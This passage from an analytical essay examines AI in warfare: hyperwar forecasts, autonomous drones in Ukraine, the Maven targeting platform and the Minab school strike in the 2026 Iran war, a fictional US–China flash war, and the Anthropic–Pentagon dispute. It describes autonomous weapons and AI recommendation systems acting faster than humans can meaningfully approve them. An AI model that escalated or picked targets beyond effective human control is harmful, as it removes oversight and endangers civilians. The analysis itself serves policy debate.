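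He also argues that the traditional mathematics of attrition no longer fits. Frederick Lanchester's 1916 laws calculate each side's losses from the enemy's numbers and a fixed measure of the enemy's effectiveness. In the best-known version, for aimed fire, fighting strength equals effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, so a force of 1,000 must be nine times as effective as a force of 3,000 to match it.

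This formula implies that speed is a weak substitute for numbers. One Ukrainian officer said that artillery had begun to fire four to seven times sooner after a target was reported. Even if that made the guns four to seven times as effective, it would only make up for an enemy 2 to 2.6 times as numerous. The real gain is probably smaller, because a faster gun crew still has to wait for targets.

The formula assumes that effectiveness never changes, but in Ukraine a new jammer can make a good drone useless within days. Kasapoğlu prefers the approach of the physicist Andrew Ilachinski, who in 1996 described combat as a contest among many semi-independent participants that keep adapting to each other. His description is more realistic, but it gives no general reason to expect the faster side to win.

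The main problem with the wider definition is that it's hard to say what would not count as hyperwar. Osinga (2024) recounts in *The Futures of War* that the US Air Force was already using data links in the 1990s to shorten the time between spotting a small moving target and attacking it. AI makes that process faster, but Kasapoğlu sets no speed or degree of automation at which it becomes hyperwar.

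Thinly held front lines are not conclusive evidence either. By Kasapoğlu's own figures, armies in the Napoleonic Wars normally placed 20,000 men on each mile of front, Germany placed about 3,500 on the Western Front in 1915, and Ukraine holds its forward line with 64 to 96. The figures do not count quite the same troops, but they show that armies were spreading out long before computers existed.

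Some findings could still count against Kasapoğlu's term "hyperwar". If brigades without AI tools struck as quickly as brigades with them, machines would not be the source of the speed. His definition also involves striking and dispersing before the enemy can respond, so a war in which both sides usually had time to respond would not fit. If faster units lost as many soldiers and vehicles per enemy loss as slower ones, it would be hard to maintain that hyperwar favours the faster side. Kasapoğlu makes none of these comparisons for the war itself, and until someone does, his term is more useful as a name for a trend than as a prediction about who will win.

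### Forecasts that it is arriving

Husain went further than Kasapoğlu. In an article whose opening appears on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Hyperwar Ascendant*, he wrote that hyperwar seemed to be the "operative paradigm" that armies around the world accepted as real, and that the decision cycle was collapsing. Allen did not co-write the article, so it is not evidence of his views.

His main American example was Replicator, a Pentagon programme from 2023 that planned to produce thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to Scharre, it produced only hundreds. The Pentagon's interest in such weapons supports Husain's claim about the direction of change, but the shortfall shows that an official plan can be far from changing how an army fights. Husain also had a commercial interest in military AI when he helped to define hyperwar, which is another reason to judge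 the forecast by what armies have fielded.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded US forces in Iraq, and Isaac Flanagan made a more detailed forecast in Foreign Affairs in March 2026. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it* (reproduced in full in QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield*, 2026), they wrote that machines in eastern Ukraine were increasingly carrying out missions at speeds no person could match. They predicted that autonomous systems would form units as large as a battalion, share information and coordinate without people, and that the side that waited for human approval would lose.

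Petraeus and Flanagan start from the jamming that already makes Ukrainian crews rely on what they programmed beforehand. The next step would be autonomy from launch, in which a machine adapts its actions from the start of a mission within limits a commander has set. They acknowledge that this exists only in an early form. Thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with the millions that people pilot.

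Their best example shows both the promise of machine-speed war and how far off it still is. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv carried out what was reportedly the first attack with only unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and dropped bombs, and no Ukrainian soldier was exposed during the first assault. But the machines did not communicate with each other, so pilots in different places watched the same video and coordinated their moves manually. Infantry then went in to take the ground.

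Human approval could still become a serious handicap. In a hypothetical case, 40 enemy vehicles cross a gap in two minutes, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each strike. The officer can approve only eight strikes in that time, and no amount of training would raise that to 40. A drone formation allowed to attack without approval for each strike could go after all 40 vehicles, if it had enough drones.

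Petraeus and Flanagan propose giving approval earlier. A commander might allow strikes on armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person's confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People still make the decision, but in more general terms, so the rules have to foresee an ambulance in the corridor or a crew that wants to surrender. If jamming cuts the link near the hospital, the formation must either hold its fire or ignore the rule, so an army that keeps the safeguard will sometimes be slower to fire than its enemy.

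The essay also warns of a flash war, though it doesn't use the term, in which both sides could be in an exchange within minutes that no commander intended. Petraeus and Flanagan want people to decide whether to escalate, but a person who learns of the exchange a few minutes later can't prevent it from starting. Their other safeguards, such as limits on area and time and conditions for breaking off, matter more here because they work without a person watching.

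They also point out that the US military has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and has not assigned any major command to write one. That is hard to reconcile with Husain's view that armies everywhere have accepted hyperwar. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO needs 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, so the forecast could come true for some armies long before others.

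### Doubts about speed itself

Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air force officer who teaches war studies at Leiden, used the war in Ukraine to test several Western ideas about future war. His *Visions on Future War* (2024) grouped them into five visions. The vision closest to hyperwar was a return of war between major powers, fought with drone swarms, "killer robots" and hypersonic missiles, in which AI might advise on a decision to attack or even make it.

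Osinga found many of the new technologies in Ukraine but not their predicted effects. Autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles had not changed the war at the strategic level, and massive cyberattacks had not produced a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Scharre says Russian cyberattacks took down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, so an attack can be extremely fast and still have little effect on the course of a war.

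Osinga explains that countermeasures quickly followed each new weapon, so that by early 2024 the average drone survived only five or six flights. Air defences also kept both sides' aircraft away from the front, which helped defenders regain the advantage. He cites another scholar's term, "primitivisation", for the possibility that a long war between states becomes cruder as it goes on.

Parts of this test are now out of date. Osinga wrote that artillery caused most casualties, but drones have since overtaken it. He also counted the Switchblade and Lancet drones as autonomous weapons, although operators usually chose their targets, so the drones' limited effect is weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

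Osinga was also cautious about his own test, arguing that Russia's early mistakes shaped the war too strongly for anyone to use it to judge earlier predictions. In the longer version of his argument, he notes that some Russian units received their orders only hours before they advanced. If a better-prepared army had taken Kyiv in a week, many writers would probably have treated the war as proof that speed wins wars.

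David Betz and M.L.R. Smith (2025) argued in *Smart Weapons, Dumb Assumptions* that Western governments had mistaken speed for strategy. They mainly criticised the American "shock and awe" doctrine of the 1990s, which held that sudden, overwhelming force could paralyse an enemy's will. They accepted that AI weapons could significantly change how armies fight, but objected to treating these weapons as a substitute for large forces, industrial production and the ability to endure losses.

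The invasion of Iraq in 2003 supports them. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but in 2007 Washington sent nearly 30,000 more troops to contain a civil war. The quick campaign had defeated the Iraqi army without settling who would govern the country.

Gaza offers similar evidence, from writers who believe in fast autonomous forces. In October 2023 Israel set out to free the hostages, destroy Hamas militarily and end its control over Gazans' lives. In March 2026 Petraeus and Flanagan called the effort to free the hostages a very important success, but judged that Israel had struggled with the other two aims and had no clear path to achieving them. Using software to produce targets faster could not give Israel a plan for who would rule Gaza.

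Betz and Smith also stress production. They reported that Russia was making about three times as many artillery shells as Ukraine's Western supporters combined, and that the United States built only 12 SM-3 interceptor missiles a year. The war with Iran later gave their argument some support. AI helped US forces plan strikes on thousands of targets, but by June 2026 those forces had used roughly half of their Patriot missiles, according to Scharre, and replacing them will take years. Faster decisions can make such a shortage worse by letting an army use up its stocks sooner.

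Ukraine mass-produces drones and directs them with shared software, so production and digital technology are not really alternatives. Neither numbers nor speed alone decided the war. Betz and Smith suggested in June 2025 that Russia's approach seemed to be winning, but Russian advances later almost stopped despite the country's advantage in shells.

These doubts are about whether speed brings victory, so they don't rule out a flash war. Even in a war that lasts for years, machines could spread the fighting to another country in ten minutes. Betz and Smith themselves worried that Ukraine's drone raid on Russia's bombers could weaken old nuclear taboos and provoke retaliation against NATO territory.

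### Earlier and later claims

For writers who were mainly responding to others' ideas, the second column gives the older claim they adopted, echoed or rejected.

| Writer | Earlier claim | Later claim | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Opposing autonomous systems could cause a flash war | The danger remains, but machine-dominated war is decades away, and AI analysis brings risks of its own | Armies adopt technology slowly, people still pilot most drones in Ukraine, and language models have reached the battlefield |
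| Kasapoğlu | Human decisions will almost vanish in hyperwar (Allen and Husain) | Ukraine is a hyperwar that people still direct | Strikes within minutes and constant adaptation in Ukraine |
| Husain | Machines will make nearly all decisions in a future hyperwar | Armies already accept hyperwar as a reality | Growing autonomy in weapons, and programmes such as Replicator |
| Petraeus and Flanagan | The more autonomous side will have a decisive edge (Allen and Husain) | Autonomous formations will defeat an enemy that waits for human approval | Jamming in Ukraine that cuts drones off from their pilots |
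| Osinga | New technology will transform war between major powers (various Western writers) | The technology matters, but defence and attrition have returned | Rapid countermeasures and a static front |
| Betz and Smith | Fast, precise attacks bring quick victories (American doctrine of the 1990s) | Mass, industry and endurance decide wars | Long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza |

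## Whether concern moved from autonomous weapons to decision support

The war in Gaza made software that recommends targets a major subject of debate, but concern about autonomous weapons continued. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress addressed these decision-support systems, while governments kept negotiating about weapons that select targets themselves.

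### Signs of a shift

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang argued in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that the focus on autonomous weapons had "overshadowed" other military uses of AI that might matter more. Their three main cases were the war in Ukraine, the war in Gaza and Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the US military's main targeting software. They noted that United Nations talks had long dealt with the last stage of targeting, when a weapon finds and hits something. By then staff have already identified, tracked and approved the target, and a mistake at any of those stages can lead even a careful pilot to strike the wrong building.

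The review came out of a research project on autonomous weapons, so Nadibaidze and colleagues had widened their field to include decision support. They still wanted governments to address both kinds of system, because people and machines share decisions in both. Researchers reviewing decision support were likely to consider it important, so the review is better evidence that they thought the subject was neglected than that most experts had changed their minds.

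The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024) complained that the talks exclude decision-support systems because governments do not regard them as weapons. The talks would therefore cover a drone that picks a house and attacks it, but not a program that picks the same house for a pilot to bomb, although the family inside faces the same danger.

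A similar gap affects the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal, but the protocol doesn't define those terms. RSIS's *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024) recommended extending these reviews to targeting software, but acknowledged the difficulty that an army could reprogram the same software to look for missing people.

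Some systems are hard to classify as either autonomous weapons or decision support. Israel's Fire Weaver takes targets from sensors, chooses the most suitable weapon and can have it ready to fire within seconds. The Israeli military has implied that people stay in the loop, but RSIS thinks the design could let the system attack on its own. The officer who approves a target normally works separately from the crew that fires, but Fire Weaver appears to merge approval and firing.

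In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups that it had co-founded, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until armies met several conditions, such as using reliable data and limiting the speed and scale of the work to what users can mentally handle. The campaign, which is named after autonomous weapons, was now also asking armies to stop using much of their decision-support software. Human Rights Watch was still separately seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons.

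### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System brings most of the steps of an American air strike into one program. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Satellites create an even bigger backlog. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a satellite company's technology chief said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's images.

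The data company Palantir builds the platform, which works roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map | Compare the sources without changing programs |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in images | Check the labels |
| List | Sorts possible targets by type and importance | Choose and approve targets |
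| Match | Ranks the available forces by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose which one to send |
| Strike and assess | Shows the results and can suggest new targets from damage reports | Order the strike and judge the results |

For example, Maven might mark a missile launcher in a satellite image. An analyst confirms this, and an officer approves the launcher as a target. Maven then shows that one aircraft could reach it in 12 minutes but is short of fuel, and that another could reach it in 20. The officer picks the second aircraft and orders the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move such information by hand between eight or nine systems.

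A large language model lets officers query Maven in ordinary English and searches thousands of detections for patterns. Anthropic's Claude did this during the first weeks of the war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collects the data could give analysts much more time to think, or it could let a smaller staff approve many more targets. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of judgement, but does not measure that quality.

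The comparison of 20 people using Maven with more than 2,000 in 2003 comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. It suggests that each person did about a hundred times as much work, but not that the smaller cell found targets faster. The 2003 cell was also handling urgent targets in a real war rather than an exercise.

How an army uses the staff it saves affects how much time it can spend reviewing each target. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each target could receive about 14 minutes of staff time. With 2,000 people, each could receive 24 hours. No public source gives the number of people who reviewed the first targets in Iran.

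### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That averages about 325 a day after the first day. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) estimates 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

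CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. This would put the old limit at about 100 targets a day, which is hard to believe. On 21 March 2003, the first day of the main air campaign against Iraq, American and allied forces launched about 500 cruise missiles, and their aircraft also dropped bombs. Even at five missiles per target, the missiles alone would have covered 100 targets. The number of targets attacked on an opening day also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are ready and how long planners have had to prepare.

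A tenfold gain is more plausible for the staff work. CSIS cites an anonymous official who said image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. If both figures were right and the gains multiplied, 50 minutes of staff work would take one minute, though the missile's flight time would stay the same.

According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. But Israel attacked an average of 429 targets a day in the first five weeks of the Gaza war. This makes the American average look less extraordinary, although Gaza is much smaller and closer to Israeli air bases, and the two militaries may count targets differently.

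Commentators soon compared Iran with Gaza. Klare quotes the Chatham House researcher Nilza Amaral, who feared that approving a target could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A concern that had mostly centred on Israel now applied to the US military.

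The comparison is limited because Lavender marked people, while the American targets included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The main risk with such sites is that a military building has changed its use, but a system like Lavender can also mistake a civilian's habits for a militant's.

According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Despite the rapid start, the war was still unresolved in late November, when Iran continued to attack US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

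### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once stood inside its perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed, but American records still described the site as part of the base. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

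Early reports on the deadly school strike in Iran mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

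Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision. All these accounts can be true, because a program can recommend a site based on a bad record and a person can then approve it.

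Two other reports describe missed chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development software to recheck old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had written a note identifying the school, but that others missed it because the military's systems did not share the information.

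| Reported failure | Could it have happened without Maven? |
|---|---|
| Records still listed the school as part of the base | Yes, the records were years old |
| An analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets | Yes, though connecting such information is one of Maven's purposes |
| Staff ignored warnings to check old intelligence | Yes, in any rushed campaign |
| Maven recommended the site | No, but a planner using the same records could have chosen it |
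| Staff trusted the recommendation too much | Possibly, since people can also trust an old file too much |
| Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | Yes, Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role |

The table suggests that Maven was relevant to the attack but did not originally cause it. The software reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, so one outdated record could become an approved target with less human work. It is unknown whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

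The time pressure was also largely self-imposed. Washington and its ally chose when to start the war, and a school next to a base could not escape or shoot back. If half of the first 1,000 targets had each needed two more hours of checking, 100 analysts could have done the work in one ten-hour day. Human Rights Watch's objection to self-imposed haste therefore applies here too.

After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could, for example, compare old and new images of every proposed site and flag a new wall or playground. This complicates the proposed moratorium, because it is unclear whether a ban on AI as the "basis" for targeting decisions would cover a program that can only remove targets from a list.

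Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. He added that militaries don't get AI tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### Warnings from before 2022

Concern about decision-support software is older than the war in Gaza. In 2018, Price and colleagues wrote in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University, that debate had focused on keeping a person in control of battlefield weapons and had mostly ignored programs that advise leaders. They illustrated the danger with an imaginary flash war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024.

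In the story, both countries have programs that analyse intelligence and recommend action, but neither can order the use of force. At 4:35 a.m., a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret military equipment on board. An American carrier group happens to enter the region ten minutes later. The Chinese program automatically prepares supplies, satellites and power stations for a possible conflict. The American program detects these preparations and warns that China may be about to attack.

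American leaders order a show of force at 5:15. The Chinese program classifies it as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. China's leaders agree at 5:20. Seven seconds later, the American program warns that missiles will land in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24 the exchange is over and millions of people are dead.

Leaders approve every attack in this scenario, so it lacks one of the usual conditions for a flash war: machines that can use force without human approval. The two sides' programs still react to each other, because each uses the other side's preparations as evidence. The leaders have so little time, and trust the programs so much, that their approval doesn't slow the escalation enough to stop it.

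In the story, neither government contacts the other. Price and colleagues wrote that the disaster would probably not have happened if the programs had recommended contact, and they proposed automatic delays before each step of an escalation. They also raised the possibility of an international ban on programs that recommend strategic attacks, eight years before the call for a moratorium on AI-based targeting.

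A real incident in the spring of 2026 had some features of this scenario. During the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it. The report was false, and its author had used AI to help prepare it, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. The mistake nearly led US forces to board the ship, but they never did, and no Chinese computer program was reacting to American moves.

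Employees were already protesting publicly against such software in 2018, when more than 3,000 at Google signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which at the time mainly analysed drone video. Google let the contract expire. Pigman writes that many of the engineers regarded autonomous targeting as a line they would not cross. They thus objected to an early decision-support tool partly because they thought it could lead to autonomous weapons.

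### Autonomous weapons after Gaza

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support still mattered. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products within six months.

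Within hours of Trump's announcement, American forces used Anthropic's tools in the first attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions did not forbid this, because officers were supposed to review every target. The company had accepted a role in a fast targeting system but refused to let its model run weapons without people. That position is consistent if one thinks that even a hurried officer can sometimes stop a bad strike and that an autonomous weapon removes that chance, though it would seem odd to someone who thinks hurried approval is close to no approval.

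A federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Diplomats also kept working on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) notes that governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

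The agreement is weak evidence of what governments feared most in 2026, because they had begun the talks long before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and diplomatic agendas change slowly. But the danger of autonomous weapons had become less hypothetical. Four months before the agreement, a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

### Whether "AI" is too broad a label

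Part of the apparent shift may come from using the word "AI" for very different systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying “AI”* that people should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. They distinguish, among others, programs that process intelligence, programs that recommend targets, drones that guide themselves for the last stretch of their flight, fully autonomous weapons, and software for supplies or paperwork.

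The events in Ukraine and Gaza support treating autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate questions. A drone with terminal guidance may lock on to the wrong truck after it loses contact with its pilot. A better camera might prevent that, but more time to review the target list would not. A program like Lavender may recommend a civilian as a target because he has a militant's old phone, which a better camera wouldn't prevent. The Lavender investigation is therefore not evidence against drones with terminal guidance, nor is a drone's hit rate evidence for programs like Lavender.

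Even "Maven" covers several tools. Its image recognition can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, its language model can leave a doubtful report out of a summary, and its ranking program can suggest an aircraft with too little fuel. Showing that the image recognition is accurate gives no information about the other two tools.

But some concerns apply to several systems. People can have too little time to stop an autonomous weapon or to question a recommendation. Wood and colleagues also set aside most effects of how armies use a system, although they accept that use usually matters more than design. An army could use the same program to check ten targets carefully or to approve a thousand quickly. A rule that covers only named products would also be easy to avoid, because an army could call its target recommender a database.

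A workable rule could therefore specify a software function and a condition for using it. For example, it might require a person to check recent images of any building that software proposes for attack, whatever the software is called and whether a pilot or an autonomous drone carries out the strike.

### An addition with older roots

Concern about decision support is better described as an addition to concern about autonomous weapons than as a replacement for it. Human Rights Watch worked on both, and governments agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons when the debate about Maven was at its height.

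Concern shifted unevenly from autonomous weapons to decision support. Concern about decision support grew most among researchers, journalists and legal scholars such as Bo and Dorsey, who had detailed accounts from Gaza and later Iran. It grew less in treaty talks, where the rules of the forum tend to exclude software that is not a weapon. No study has counted how much attention each subject received before and after 2023, so the size of the change is uncertain.

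The added concern about decision support was partly a return to an older worry. Armies have used computers to support decisions since at least the 1970s, and the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983 came from a system that could warn people but not act on its own. Scharre had also warned in 2016 about operators who trust a machine too readily.

Earlier writers worried mainly about one terrible decision made too quickly. Gaza and Iran led critics to worry also about a long series of smaller decisions that nobody examines closely. Petrov had to judge a single alarm, and the fictional leaders in PRISM faced a few recommendations in one morning. The officers who used Lavender and Maven handled hundreds or thousands of targets, most of which could not threaten them within seconds.
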